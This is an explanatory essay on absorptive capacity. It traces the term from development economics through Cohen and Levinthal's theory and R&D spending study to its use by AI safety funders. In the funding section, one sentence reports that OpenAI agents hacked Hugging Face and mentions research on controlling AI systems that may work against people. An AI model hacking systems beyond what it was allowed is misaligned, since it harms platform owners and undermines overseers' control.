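# Absorptive capacity: from a theory of how firms learn to a phrase about AI safety funding

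## What does it mean for an organization to absorb money, people or knowledge?

Absorptive capacity is the ability of an organization or a country to take in something from outside and put it to good use, or the amount it can take in. Development economists have applied the term to capital since the 1950s. Management researchers use it for a firm's ability to recognize, assimilate and apply outside knowledge. More recently, charities and their donors have begun to ask how much money an organization or a whole field can "absorb". Funders of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, now use the term this way too.

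An invented example can show how these uses differ. A nonprofit that studies how to detect deception in AI models has twenty staff, including eight senior researchers, and spends $6 million a year. In the same month, a foundation offers it another $4 million, ten researchers from a lab that is closing ask to join it, and other groups start publishing several relevant findings a week. Can it absorb the money, the people and the knowledge?

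Money is easier to receive than people or knowledge, since it takes only one bank transfer. The nonprofit could rent more computing power, raise salaries and spend the whole sum within the year without starting a new project. Its accounts would not show whether the staff had learned more about deception in AI models. Nick Allardice (2026), in *The Absorption Problem*, makes this point with a museum endowment, which can take in any sum because donors ask so little of it. Allardice, who runs GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty, also cites an experiment in Kenya in which researchers randomly assigned the same contract-teacher program to a charity or to the government. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations where the charity ran the program and did not rise detectably where the government did. The experiment compared two managers rather than two sums of money,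 so it is only indirect evidence about growth, but it shows that an organization can carry out a program with no detectable benefit.

The nonprofit can leave money in an account at almost no cost, but the ten researchers each need a project and a supervisor from their first day. If each newcomer takes up a fifth of a senior researcher's week for six months, the ten together use the time of two senior researchers, a quarter of what the nonprofit has, before they have produced much. Coordination grows too. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so going from 20 to 30 staff raises the number of pairs from 190 to 435. Most of those pairs will rarely speak, so the figure is only an upper limit on the burden. Still, Allardice uses the same arithmetic to explain why fast hiring lowers an organization's capacity before raising it. The nonprofit may be doing less research three months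 after the hires than before them, but much more after two years.

Anyone at the nonprofit can download a published paper without waiting for an offer, and reading it doesn't use it up. But to absorb the findings, the staff must notice which papers matter, follow their arguments and change experiments because of them, which requires someone who already knows the area. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, cite psychologists who suggested that people can nominally acquire knowledge but use it poorly because they lack the background to understand it. A failure to absorb knowledge is also harder to see than an unspent grant or an idle researcher, because the nonprofit may never find out that a paper somebody skimmed would have saved it a year of work.

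### Three senses of the term

In its oldest sense, absorptive capacity is the amount of investment or aid a country can use at an acceptable return. The idea slightly predates the phrase. Demuth (1949), speaking for the World Bank, told a United Nations commission that one striking lesson was how limited the Bank's poorer member countries were in their ability "to absorb capital quickly". Economists were using the phrase itself by the late 1950s. *Absorptive Capacity* (Adler 1965), a study of the concept for the Brookings Institution, lists a 1958 book by the economist Albert Hirschman among the works that refer to it. Its foreword already includes the complaint that the term "means different things to different people".

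The knowledge sense dates from 1989 and 1990, when Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal published two papers on why companies do research. They used "absorptive capacity" to mean a firm's ability to absorb knowledge, which depends largely on what the firm already knows. This meaning differs from the economists' more than the shared name suggests. A country's capacity for capital is a quantity that can be stated in dollars per year and that a large enough loan will exceed, while a firm's ability to absorb knowledge isn't expressed as a maximum number of papers.

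In the most recent and loosest sense, the funding sense, an organization or a field "absorbs" money or people. Piper (2021) described how GiveWell, which evaluates charities, chose to spread part of its growing funds over several years because it believed that its best charities lacked the capacity to absorb them at once. By 2026 the phrase "absorptive capacity" was common enough for a GiveWell employee to remark that people use it "in a bunch of ways". The funding sense seems much closer to the capital sense than to Cohen and Levinthal's, since funding and capital are both sums of money. But this resemblance is weak evidence that one came from the other, and funders may have taken the verb "absorb" from ordinary speech.

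### Effective altruism, AI safety and who pays

Much of the talk about absorbing money comes from effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit* describes it as a field of research into which problems matter most and how best to solve them, and a movement of people who act on the answers. The causes vary widely. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* cites the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, and animal welfare organizations as examples. Reducing the risks of advanced AI is another main cause.

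AI safety organizations do several kinds of work. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, studies how people can keep control of AI systems that may be working against them. In 2026 its chief scientist helped investigate how a group of OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Epoch AI publishes data and benchmarks on AI progress. Other groups train newcomers or work on policy. AI companies also employ safety researchers, and pay them as they pay other staff. Independent groups usually have little to sell, so grants fund much of their work.

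Most of that money has come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its report *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists commitments to AI safety of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compiles estimates for eleven funders, and Coefficient accounts for roughly 70% of their giving in 2025 and a little over half of what they are expected to give in 2026. Many of these figures are guesses and some money is counted twice, but Coefficient's share is too large for that to matter much. If its staff conclude that the field can't absorb more money, few other funders could make up the difference.

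Offers as large as the invented one do occur. Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double what the foundation had given it in the previous four years, while Epoch roughly triples its capacity. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured that sum in commitments during 2025. Coefficient also encourages its grantees to think about how they could spend more, including on computing and higher salaries, the two things on which the invented nonprofit could spend its grant fastest. These may well be good uses of the grant if slow experiments or departing staff are holding the research back.

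### The next dollar and the funding bar

A funder deciding on a grant needs to know what an organization would do with the next sum of money, which can differ greatly from what it does with the money it has. Economists call the extra result from the next unit of money or labor the marginal return. Suppose the nonprofit's director would spend the $4 million on the most useful things first. The first million pays for computing that researchers are already waiting for, and yields four useful studies. The second hires two people the director has wanted for a year, and yields three. The third goes to a project that nobody on the staff is keen to lead, and yields one. The fourth pays for a bigger office and a conference, and yields at most half a study. The grant averages about two studies per million dollars, roughly four times what the last million yields.

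The funder also needs a funding bar, the lowest expected return per dollar at which it will make a grant. If m(x) is the return on the x-th million, which falls as x rises, and b is the bar, then the amount the nonprofit can absorb, in millions of dollars, is the largest x for which m(x) ≥ b. With a bar of two studies per million, the nonprofit can absorb $2 million. If the funder lowers the bar to one study per million, that amount rises to $3 million, although nothing about the nonprofit has changed.

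Adler made the same point about countries. The lower the return an investor will accept, the higher a country's absorptive capacity. There would be an absolute limit only if, beyond some level of investment, no opportunity offered a positive return, which Adler thought conceivable but unlikely. So "this organization can absorb $2 million" is incomplete without the minimum acceptable return.

They should also specify a time period. Coefficient Giving, explaining why it would rather give now than in two years, writes that organizations "need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans." With a year to find a good leader for the unloved third project, the nonprofit might get three studies out of that million instead of one.

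Marginal returns on money and on labor can also differ greatly within the same organization. *Constraints on effective altruism*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, describes two hypothetical organizations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable to hire. The other has under $1 million and cannot afford to hire the suitable people who have applied. Another grant would do little for the first and a great deal for the second, but a donor told only that neither can grow at present would not know which to fund.

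### What a donor does with the claim

Claims about absorption can decide whether donors give. In a comment on the Forum post *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026), the GiveWell employee mentioned above recalled that many people had expected GiveWell's grants to top out at $500 million to $600 million that year, and had inferred that it had no "absorptive capacity" left in the near term. Coefficient then announced a $1 billion commitment, GiveWell found new opportunities, and its expected grantmaking roughly doubled. The employee has an obvious interest in the matter, and another commenter defended donors who prefer to wait, because GiveWell had granted less than it received in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and a projection is not yet a grant. That reply is fair, but the earlier ceiling was also only a projection, and it poorly predicted what GiveWell's researchers would find once they had more to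 spend.

The word also shapes what donors want to pay for. In an interview with Dimagi, a global health technology company, Allardice described a dinner with about half a dozen people who had become rich very quickly. He asked how they would split $100 between making GiveDirectly's work more cost-effective, raising more funds and increasing its ability to absorb money. They all put $80 toward absorption. That may be sensible for GiveDirectly, which has a lot of evidence for cash transfers and whose job is to pass money on. The invented nonprofit has to turn money into research instead, so being able to spend faster would be worth much less to it.

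The money that could go to AI safety is growing fast. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven co-founders alone have said they will give away shares worth $112 billion at the initial offering price, though much of that may go to other causes. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026) forecasts that the field will be able to spend only $0.92 billion responsibly in 2028, and that about $20 billion will accumulate between 2028 and 2032, which donors could hold, release in stages or spend on building capacity. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* (2026) estimates that gifts to AI safety nonprofits already total about $1.6 billion in 2026, and its author thinks the field is spending too little and that an additional dollar would still do a lot of good.

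The forecast and the post probably count different things. The forecast starts from $0.22 billion in 2025, when Coefficient alone committed $351 million, and a commitment made in one year may pay for three years of work. Even so, the comparison casts some doubt on the forecast, because Coefficient alone expects to commit more in 2026 than the whole field could use well in 2028 under the forecast. Either Coefficient has a lower bar than the forecaster, or the forecast's ceiling is too low. Donors who trust the forecast will keep most of their money invested for years, while those who trust the post will look for more groups to fund now.

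## Why do Cohen and Levinthal say a firm needs prior knowledge to use outside knowledge?

Cohen and Levinthal start from a point the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon suggested in 1958, that most innovations come from borrowing rather than invention. Firms in the same industry can read the same journals and take apart the same products, yet some benefit much more than others.

Cohen and Levinthal say a firm has to recognize the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it, and apply it to commercial ends. Suppose a university laboratory publishes a way to stop bacteria from growing on hospital walls. Somebody at a paint company has to see that the finding could matter for paint, the company's chemists have to understand how the method works, and the company then has to make a paint that hospitals will buy. If it fails at any of these steps, it gains little from the finding.

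Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm's ability to use outside knowledge depends mostly on prior related knowledge, which is knowledge close enough to the new material to help the firm learn it. This can be as basic as a shared vocabulary or as advanced as familiarity with the latest experiments. Firms often acquire it without trying to. A company that does its own research and development (R&D) gets better at using other people's research, and a company that runs its own factory can better judge a new way to automate one. Firms can also acquire it deliberately, for example by sending staff for advanced technical training.

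Cohen and Levinthal mostly argue for their theory rather than measure it, drawing on other people's studies of students, engineers and laboratories. They use data on American manufacturers to test one consequence, that a company's R&D spending should respond to how much there is to learn outside and how hard it is to learn. They don't measure how knowledge moves inside a firm, what mix of expertise its teams have, or how often firms fall permanently behind, so the evidence for those parts of the theory depends on the quality of the studies they cite.

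### Learning by association

Cohen and Levinthal begin their argument with individual memory. Some psychologists they cite hold that people store new things by linking them to concepts they already have, so someone with more concepts, and more connections among them, can add another more easily. Peter Lindsay and Donald Norman argued that hearing a word many times isn't enough to learn it, because a word is only a label for a structure in memory, and that structure has to exist first.

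In a more direct example, Anderson, Farrell and Sauers compared students learning LISP as their first programming language with students who had already learned Pascal. The Pascal students learned LISP much more effectively, partly because they better understood what various programming concepts meant. The two languages look very different, so knowing Pascal's punctuation would have helped them little. Students who have already finished one programming course may simply like programming more, which could explain some of the difference. But Pirolli and Anderson found something similar among students writing new programs. Almost all of them worked by analogy with example programs, and their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked.

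Psychologists disagreed about why earlier learning helps later learning. Some called it "learning to learn", meaning that practice makes people better at learning itself. William Estes thought this was a misnomer, because experienced learners may just have less left to learn. Cohen and Levinthal don't choose between these views, since prior knowledge matters in both. If practice improves learning in general, a company with excellent chemists should also be fairly quick to pick up biology, but if Estes was right, it will be quick only where biology overlaps with chemistry. The rest of Cohen and Levinthal's theory is closer to Estes's view, because they treat absorptive capacity as specific to a field.

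Brief exposure to a subject does little to help later learning. Harry Harlow, who studied learning mostly in monkeys, concluded that if practice on one kind of problem stops before the learner has reliably mastered it, little carries over to the next. So the paint company would probably gain little from sending a chemist on a two-day microbiology course.

People learn best what is close to what they already know, so their expertise changes slowly. That is a problem when nobody can tell which field the next useful finding will come from. A person with a broad background is more likely to know something related to the finding, and also more likely to combine ideas in new ways. Cohen and Levinthal therefore think some prior knowledge should be very close to the new knowledge, so that people can understand it, and some should be more varied, so that they can find a use for it.

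### Why a firm's capacity is more than the sum of its members'

A company could hire many fast learners and still make poor use of outside knowledge, because the person who first reads about a finding is often not the person who can apply it. At the paint company, the chemist who understands the bacteria paper has to explain it to the people who run the factory, and someone has to ask the sales staff what hospitals want. So a firm's capacity depends on how knowledge enters the firm, how it moves between and within departments, and whether people know who else knows what. Cohen and Levinthal cite work by Kim Clark and Takahiro Fujimoto, who found that the speed of product development depended strongly on the links between its overlapping stages. A design is likely to have more problems if one department simply hands it to the next.

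Some firms rely on gatekeepers, employees who follow outside developments and translate them for their colleagues. Gatekeepers are most useful when the outsiders' expertise differs a lot from the staff's. The paint chemists might need one for microbiology but not for new binders, which they can read about themselves. Even with binders, a gatekeeper could save everyone else the time of following new developments.

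Even a good gatekeeper can fail. In a fast-changing field, it may be unclear which part of the firm could use a piece of news, and one person will often send it to the wrong place or to nobody. Cohen and Levinthal think it is better in such cases to give a fairly broad range of employees some contact with the outside. Gatekeepers also need colleagues who can understand them. If none of the chemists knows what a cell membrane is, a brilliant microbiologist's briefings will do them little good. The whole group needs some background, and may need a lot if its members' specialties are far apart.

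Colleagues therefore need some shared knowledge, but if they all know the same things, they will all miss the same findings. Suppose useful findings are equally likely to come from any of ten fields, and the paint company has five researchers who can each master two. If all five know the same two fields, they can easily talk to one another but can follow only a fifth of the useful findings. If no two of them share a field, together they can follow every finding, but nobody can explain one to a colleague who knows the field. As a compromise, the first researcher could know fields one and two, the second fields two and three, and so on. The five would then cover six of the ten fields, and each would share a field with at least one colleague.

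Cohen and Levinthal recommend this kind of partial overlap, though they give no numbers. They mention the Japanese practice of moving R&D staff through marketing and manufacturing, often for several years at a time, which gives departments some shared knowledge and broadens what the staff who move know. They are warier of learning by doing, because practice makes a firm better at what it already does but doesn't add to the variety of what its staff know. It may even reduce that variety, as staff forget what they no longer use.

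### Not invented here

A team can also become so specialized that its shared expertise makes it harder to take in outside ideas. Cohen and Levinthal connect this with the not-invented-here syndrome, engineers' name for a group's belief that outsiders could not produce anything important in its field. Their evidence is a study of 50 project groups in the laboratory of a large American corporation, first reported in Katz and Allen's 1980 working paper, *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*.

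On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, the laboratory's professionals reported whom they had talked to about work. Managers used a seven-point scale to rate each project they knew well enough to judge. Groups whose members averaged less than 1.5 years on the project scored 4.29. Those between 1.5 and five years scored 4.8 to 4.9, and those with five years or more scored 4.07. Age doesn't seem to explain the decline. Among groups that had been together for at least 2.5 years, more time on the project was still associated with lower ratings after Katz and Allen controlled for age, while age had almost no association with ratings after they controlled for time on the project.

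Longer-serving groups also talked less with professionals outside the company (a correlation of −0.32), as expected from the syndrome. Katz and Allen had expected these groups to talk more among themselves, but they talked less. They suggest that members may have specialized in separate parts of the project. If so, these groups may have had too little shared knowledge rather than too much, which is nearly the reverse of Cohen and Levinthal's tentative explanation. The result doesn't refute that explanation, because people who share a vocabulary might also need fewer conversations. Katz and Allen counted conversations but did not measure what anyone knew, so their study can't show which explanation is right.

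For groups developing new products or processes, the decline in ratings had more to do with losing touch with marketing, manufacturing and other parts of the corporation than with outside professionals. Katz and Allen think this is because development groups get most of their outside technology through gatekeepers. None of the five longest-serving development groups had a gatekeeper, which is suggestive, but five groups are very few. The published version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), attributes the decline to weaker communication within groups and with critical outside sources.

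### Can a firm buy what it doesn't know?

When new knowledge has to fit in with the rest of a firm's work, Cohen and Levinthal think the firm can only partly make up for lacking it by hiring people who have it, paying consultants or acquiring another company. Much of what a product developer needs to know is about the firm itself, such as its equipment, its procedures and whom to ask. The paint company's new microbiologist, for example, may be an expert on bacteria but not know which additives will ruin a batch. Much of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to write it down, so newcomers can learn it only by working there.

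They also think some people need both kinds of knowledge. They quote V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, who argued for keeping the laboratory inside the company because its researchers had to understand both the state of the art and the telephone system's problems. Vyssotsky was defending his employer's arrangement, so the quote is better as an illustration than as evidence.

Better evidence comes from Denis Lee and Thomas Allen, whose article *Integrating New Technical Staff* (1982) Cohen and Levinthal cite on how slowly new technical staff integrate. In the working paper behind it, *Organizational Integration of New Technical Staff* (1981), Lee and Allen compared 175 veterans of a chemical-industry laboratory with 68 newcomers who had been there for less than two years. About 70% of the newcomers had worked elsewhere, and the newcomers published more on average than the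 veterans did. But on average they had fewer technical conversations with colleagues each week.

| Technical contacts per week | Newcomers | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Within the laboratory | 24.8 | 29.4 |
| With other parts of the corporation | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Outside the corporation | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The gap was much larger in product and process development than these averages suggest. New development engineers had less than a third as many contacts with other divisions of the laboratory as veterans did, and only a sixth as many where the technology or the market was changing quickly. Those contacts were probably useful, since managers gave higher ratings to development projects that had more of them. New researchers had less than half as many contacts with other divisions as veterans did, but Lee and Allen found no sign that this hurt research projects. They think research terms and standards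 vary less between organizations, so a new researcher has less to learn about the place. These findings fit Cohen and Levinthal's use of the study, which they apply particularly to staff who work on products and processes. They support a general claim that firms can't hire expertise much less.

How long integration takes is less certain. Lee and Allen took their two-year cutoff from Gerstberger, whose doctoral thesis found that new technical employees need about two years to join an organization's internal network. Their own study compared different people over the same 15 weeks rather than following newcomers as they settled in. Some of the gap could also exist because people who never fit in leave before they become veterans.

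The laboratory also seems to be the same one that Katz and Allen studied. Both papers describe about 735 employees, including 345 professionals whose conversations the researchers sampled over 15 weeks. So the main studies behind the not-invented-here and slow-integration arguments probably cover only one company, in a fairly mature branch of the chemical industry. A young company in a new field might integrate people much faster, if only because it has fewer habits for them to learn.

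A firm can sometimes avoid the problem by buying a product with the knowledge already built in. Cohen and Levinthal expect such innovations to spread faster because users need less expertise. The paint company could buy a ready-made antibacterial additive without learning how it works, although it might then struggle to tell a good additive from a bad one. Joint research ventures help less, because a company that helps pay for a shared laboratory in a fast-moving field still has to employ staff who can use the results.

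### Path dependence and lockout

A firm's history matters because there are limits on how much absorptive capacity it can buy. If a complete, working capacity were for sale at the market price, a firm that had ignored a field for ten years could catch up as cheaply as a newcomer. Cohen and Levinthal argue that absorptive capacity is path-dependent, meaning that what a firm can learn now depends on what it learned before. Knowledge of a field makes further knowledge of it cheaper to acquire. It also helps the firm interpret early advances and so predict which technologies will pay off. Those predictions affect whether the firm thinks more learning is worth paying for.

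In the extreme case, a firm that has stopped investing in a field can no longer recognize or use advances in it, a state called lockout. Suppose the paint company closed its small microbiology group ten years ago, and rebuilding it would now cost $12 million. An advance that the group could use would be worth $50 million. Experts in the field put the chance of one at 40%, so the expected gain is $20 million and the company should rebuild. But it no longer employs anyone who can judge the field's prospects, and its managers still believe the 10% estimate they had when they closed the group. They decide not to rebuild because they expect a gain of only $5 million, which is less than the cost.

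If rebuilding costs $25 million instead, the company should stay out even if its managers learn the true odds, because it has fallen too far behind for catching up to be worthwhile. Cohen and Levinthal count both mechanisms as causes of lockout and expect them to compound each other. Good advice could rescue the company in the first case, but in the second it would need a cheaper way to rebuild.

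In both cases, every decision may have been reasonable given what the managers knew at the time. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that the not-invented-here syndrome is sometimes lockout too. Staff may reject an outside idea because it is too far from what they know for them to see its value, and this looks like a mistake only in retrospect. They find it ironic that "the firm needs to have some absorptive capacity already to value it appropriately." Managers can usually estimate what a machine will earn before they buy it, but with absorptive capacity, the ability to make that estimate is part of what they would be paying for.

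Expertise can also change what a firm aims for. In March and Simon's account, firms look for new ideas after they miss a target. Cohen and Levinthal add that firms with a lot of expertise, such as Hewlett-Packard and Sony, tend to set their targets by what the technology makes possible, so they start looking before anything has gone wrong. Firms with less expertise wait until profits or market share fall. Each habit reinforces itself, because searching builds the expertise that leads to more searching. Cohen and Levinthal concede that both kinds of firm can coexist only where competition is weak enough for the slower ones to survive. In semiconductors, only the aggressive firms seemed to survive. Lockout might therefore be hardest to observe in the industries where it does the most damage, because the firms it affected would already have closed.

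The evidence for lockout is thin. Cohen and Levinthal mention the calculator industry, which a number of firms left when electronic devices replaced electromechanical ones. That is consistent with lockout, but some of these firms may have understood electronics and lacked the right factories or the money to build them. They also cite Robert Reich's fear in 1987 that Monsanto might never be able to return after it stopped making one type of silicon, but this was only a worry about one company's future. A count of the firms that left a fast-moving field, tried to come back, and succeeded would be more useful evidence. It also seems unlikely that many firms remain ignorant forever, since managers who know nothing about a technology can still see a rival's sales. But they may well find out late, when catching up costs more.

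Cohen and Levinthal (1994), in *Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm*, modeled the decision to invest in absorptive capacity, first for a monopolist and then for an established firm facing a new competitor. Joglekar, Bohl and Hamburg (1997), in *Comments on “Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm”*, admired the concept but thought the model should have included the firm's ability to defend itself against an outside technology. They also thought the modeled firm's way of maximizing profit was inconsistent with how well it assesses probabilities. Lockout depends on what firms believe, so this objection bears directly on it. A firm sophisticated enough to plan its investments well might also suspect that its forecasts were out of date and pay someone to check them. In their *Reply to “Comments on ‘Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm’”*, Cohen and Levinthal defended the monopoly case as a way to capture path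 dependence. The exchange was about whether the model was sound and could not establish how common lockout is.

Cohen and Levinthal think firms are most likely to invest too little when the knowledge they need is unrelated to their current work. The paint company learns about binders by making paint, but it would have to pay separately to learn microbiology, and its managers may never think of doing so. If they do, they have to take chemists away from products that sell now, for a benefit that nobody can measure. Absorptive capacity doesn't appear in a company's accounts, so for their own test Cohen and Levinthal looked at R&D spending, which does.

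## How did Cohen and Levinthal test the theory on company research spending?

Economists already had an explanation for why companies spend what they do on research, but it didn't include absorptive capacity. It assumed that R&D produces only new information. Firms have trouble keeping that information to themselves, and economists use the term "spillovers" for the useful knowledge that leaks from one firm's research to other firms. In the traditional view, which goes back to Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow around 1960, spillovers discourage research because a firm pays the whole cost of a discovery but gets only part of the profit.

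Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that R&D has "two faces", because it builds absorptive capacity as well as producing discoveries. A firm therefore has a reason to do more research when many of its competitors' findings leak, so that it can use them. This would also explain why some companies pay for basic research even though most of the findings become public. They may want enough background to exploit a university's discovery quickly, or to follow soon after a competitor's breakthrough.

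Spillovers still give companies the traditional reason to do less research, so their net effect depends on whether that reason is stronger than the reason to do more. In their 1989 paper, Cohen and Levinthal modeled how much research companies choose to do and tested the model on American manufacturers.

### A model of what a firm learns

The central equation gives the knowledge that a firm gains in a given period:

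new knowledge = own research + absorptive capacity × (share that spills over × rivals' research + knowledge from outside the industry)

Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, extends the model and explains its terms. Absorptive capacity is a fraction between 0, where a firm learns only from its own research, and 1, where it learns everything available outside. The share of research that spills over also lies between 0 and 1. Capacity rises with the firm's own research, but each extra unit adds less than the last.

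Suppose the paint company does 10 units of research, its rivals do 100 in total, half of the rivals' findings leak, and universities and government laboratories supply another 50. If the company's capacity is 0.2, it gains 10 + 0.2 × (50 + 50) = 30 units of knowledge. If it doubles its research to 20, and this raises its capacity to 0.3, it gains 20 + 0.3 × (50 + 50) = 50 units. Half of the 20 additional units are its own findings, and the other half come from absorbing more of what others found.

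The same point can be made in general. Write M for own research, a(M) for capacity, s for the share that spills over, R for rivals' research and T for knowledge from outside the industry. The knowledge gained from a little more research is then

1 + a′(M) × (sR + T),

where a′(M) is the increase in capacity per extra unit of research. The 1 is the traditional face of R&D and the rest is the new one. A larger s makes the second part larger, so more leakage makes research a better way to learn. If anyone could use outside knowledge without special expertise, a′(M) would be zero and only the traditional face would be left.

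The equation doesn't limit how much a firm can absorb. If rivals' research rose from 100 units to 1,000, the paint company would still absorb a fifth of whatever leaked, with the same chemists working the same hours. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, consider it unsatisfactory that capacity in the model depends on a firm's own research but not on its rivals' research. Cohen and Levinthal recognize that a firm needs more staff to keep up with a faster-moving field, but they treat this as part of the field's difficulty.

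The equation also leaves out the cost of finding leaked knowledge, as if it automatically reached any firm with the capacity to absorb it. Dreyfus adds a cost of searching, which covers anything from attending trade meetings to taking apart a competitor's product, and concludes that search and research each raise the return on the other.

### When leaks encourage research

To see when the new reason could outweigh the old one, suppose the rivals' 100 units come from ten companies that each do 10 units of research and have a capacity of 0.2. If nothing leaked between companies, the paint company would raise its knowledge from 20 units to 35 by doubling its research, a gain of 15. With half of all findings leaking, the gain is 20, so leaks make the extra research worth five more units to the company.

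But half of the company's ten extra units leak too. Each of the ten competitors absorbs a fifth of those five units, so together they gain ten. Leaks encourage the paint company to do the extra research only if a unit of knowledge in a competitor's hands costs it less than half of what a unit in its own hands earns. (In the full model, each further unit of knowledge also earns a firm less than the one before, which weakens the encouragement somewhat.)

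How much a competitor's gain hurts a company depends on what Cohen and Levinthal call interdependence. If only two companies make hospital paint, an improvement by one may take many of the other's customers, but with fifty sellers it will usually do much less damage to any one company. So they expect spillovers to encourage research spending more, or at least discourage it less, in more competitive markets.

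They expect the same where learning is harder, though this is less obvious. Suppose 10 units of research give a capacity of only 0.1, and 20 units give 0.25. If the company doubles its research, leaks now raise its gain from 17.5 units to 25, while its competitors together absorb only five units. The paint company would do the extra research even if each unit its competitors absorbed cost it as much as each unit of its own earned. Research adds more to the company's capacity than it did in the easier field, and competitors are worse at using what the company leaks.

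This can't be true of every difficult field, because if a subject were so hard that nobody in the industry could absorb any of it, a bit more research wouldn't help. Leahy and Neary point out that the 1989 model assumes research always adds more to absorptive capacity as difficulty increases, which they find plausible only when difficulty is fairly low. In their own model, the learning benefit of research first rises with difficulty and then falls.

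A more serious problem is that each competitor in the example does 10 units of research whatever the paint company does, while real competitors would react. According to *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush* (Grünfeld, 2001), the 1989 paper could not solve for all of these reactions, and referred readers to a technical note that used numerical simulations to argue that its conclusions still held. Grünfeld worked out the reactions for two competing firms, using simple demand and cost functions. In that model, the effect of research on learning leads firms to do more research only if the market is small or the effect is weak. Otherwise they do less, because a firm that learns well gives its competitor a reason to do less research, and so has less to learn from. Cohen and Levinthal would also expect leaks to be most damaging in a market with just two firms, so the result narrows their prediction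 without showing that it fails in an industry with many companies.

Even where spillovers encourage research, companies may do less of it than would be best for society. Aghion and Jaravel note in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that the increase is relative to a world with no spillovers, and that firms still ignore much of the benefit their findings bring to others.

### Testing the model without measuring capacity

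Cohen and Levinthal combined two sources of data. The Federal Trade Commission had collected sales and R&D figures for separate lines of business within large companies. The economist Richard Levin and his colleagues had surveyed R&D lab managers about where useful knowledge in their industry came from and how well companies could protect their inventions. The combined sample covers 1,719 business units of 318 firms in 151 lines of business. Cohen and Levinthal used it to try to explain each unit's company-financed R&D spending from 1975 to 1977 as a percentage of its sales, counting transfers to other parts of the company as sales.

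The sample is less informative than its size suggests because Cohen and Levinthal averaged the survey answers within each line of business. Every unit in the same line therefore has the same score for, say, the relevance of chemistry, which leaves at most 151 different scores to compare. About a quarter of the firms also did no R&D in at least one year, and it wasn't clear whether a theory about how much firms learn should also explain why some do no research at all. Cohen and Levinthal therefore ran the analysis on the full sample and on a subset of 1,302 units, and mostly reported results that held in both.

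None of these data measure how much any firm absorbed or how hard it was to learn in a given industry. Cohen and Levinthal thought learning would be harder if knowledge was complex, built heavily on earlier findings, changed fast, was not written down, or was not aimed at the firm's needs. They used the last of these. A metallurgist is often trying to solve a manufacturer's problem, but a university physicist usually isn't. So they assumed that companies need to do more of their own research to use basic science than to use applied science.

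Managers had rated the relevance of eleven fields on a seven-point scale. Cohen and Levinthal counted biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics as basic, and the other seven, which included computer science, medical science and metallurgy, as applied. Levin's group had classed geology as basic, but Cohen and Levinthal moved it to applied because geologists reason mainly from observation and mining and oil companies use geology so much. Their argument is reasonable, but the line between the two groups is partly a matter of judgment.

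### More research where basic science matters

If the theory is right, an industry in which basic science is more relevant should do more research than one in which applied science is more relevant by the same amount. The results fit this prediction. When Cohen and Levinthal estimated a single effect for all basic fields and another for all applied fields, they got 0.189 for basic science and −0.080 for applied science. For a business with sales of $100 million, one more point of relevance for a basic field was associated with about $189,000 more R&D spending a year, and one more point for an applied field with about $80,000 less. The difference between the two estimates was statistically significant at the 1% level under all three estimation methods they used.

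The negative figure fits the model, although it may seem strange that useful science would reduce research. A company that can use outside findings without much expertise gets a lot of knowledge cheaply and has less need to produce its own.

Computer science was the one field that went against the prediction. When Cohen and Levinthal estimated each field separately, its effect was similar to those of some basic sciences, while every other applied field had a lower effect than the basic ones. They suggest that computer science had advanced so quickly over the previous two decades that companies needed a lot of research just to keep up. Pace was already on their list of things that make learning hard, but they used it to explain only computer science and did not rate the other ten fields for it. Rating all eleven fields on both pace and aim before looking at the spending would have been more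 convincing.

Cohen and Levinthal made a similar prediction about four outside sources of knowledge. They expected universities to be associated with the most company research spending, because the knowledge universities produce is least aimed at a company's needs, followed by government laboratories, suppliers of materials and suppliers of equipment. The estimates followed that order, but the differences between adjacent sources were often too small to be sure of. The difference between government laboratories and materials suppliers was statistically significant under two of the three methods, and the difference between the two kinds of supplier under only one.

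A simpler explanation might account for much of this. Industries close to basic science may have more profitable things to invent. Cohen and Levinthal remark that new knowledge pays off far more in semiconductors than in steel, and a semiconductor company would spend more on research for that reason even if it had nothing to learn from anyone else. They left this out of their model because they found that including it gave the same qualitative predictions. But if both explanations predict the same pattern, finding that pattern doesn't show which one is right.

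### More research where knowledge leaks

The results on spillovers are more distinctive, because under the traditional view, leaks should discourage research. Cohen and Levinthal measured leaks indirectly, using managers' ratings of six ways to protect an invention, including patents, secrecy and getting to market first. They took the highest of the six ratings in each industry, assuming that little leaks where at least one method works well.

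Good protection against leaks went with a larger increase in research in industries that relied more on applied science than in those that relied more on basic science. Leaks therefore seemed to discourage research less where learning was harder, as predicted, and the difference was significant at the 5% level. Protection also mattered more in industries where a few companies made most of the sales, which fits the prediction about interdependence. A second check on interdependence, based on how strongly customers respond to price, found an effect in the predicted direction, but it was significant under only one method. These results are harder to explain by some industries having more to invent, since that alone would not make the effect of protection vary in this way.

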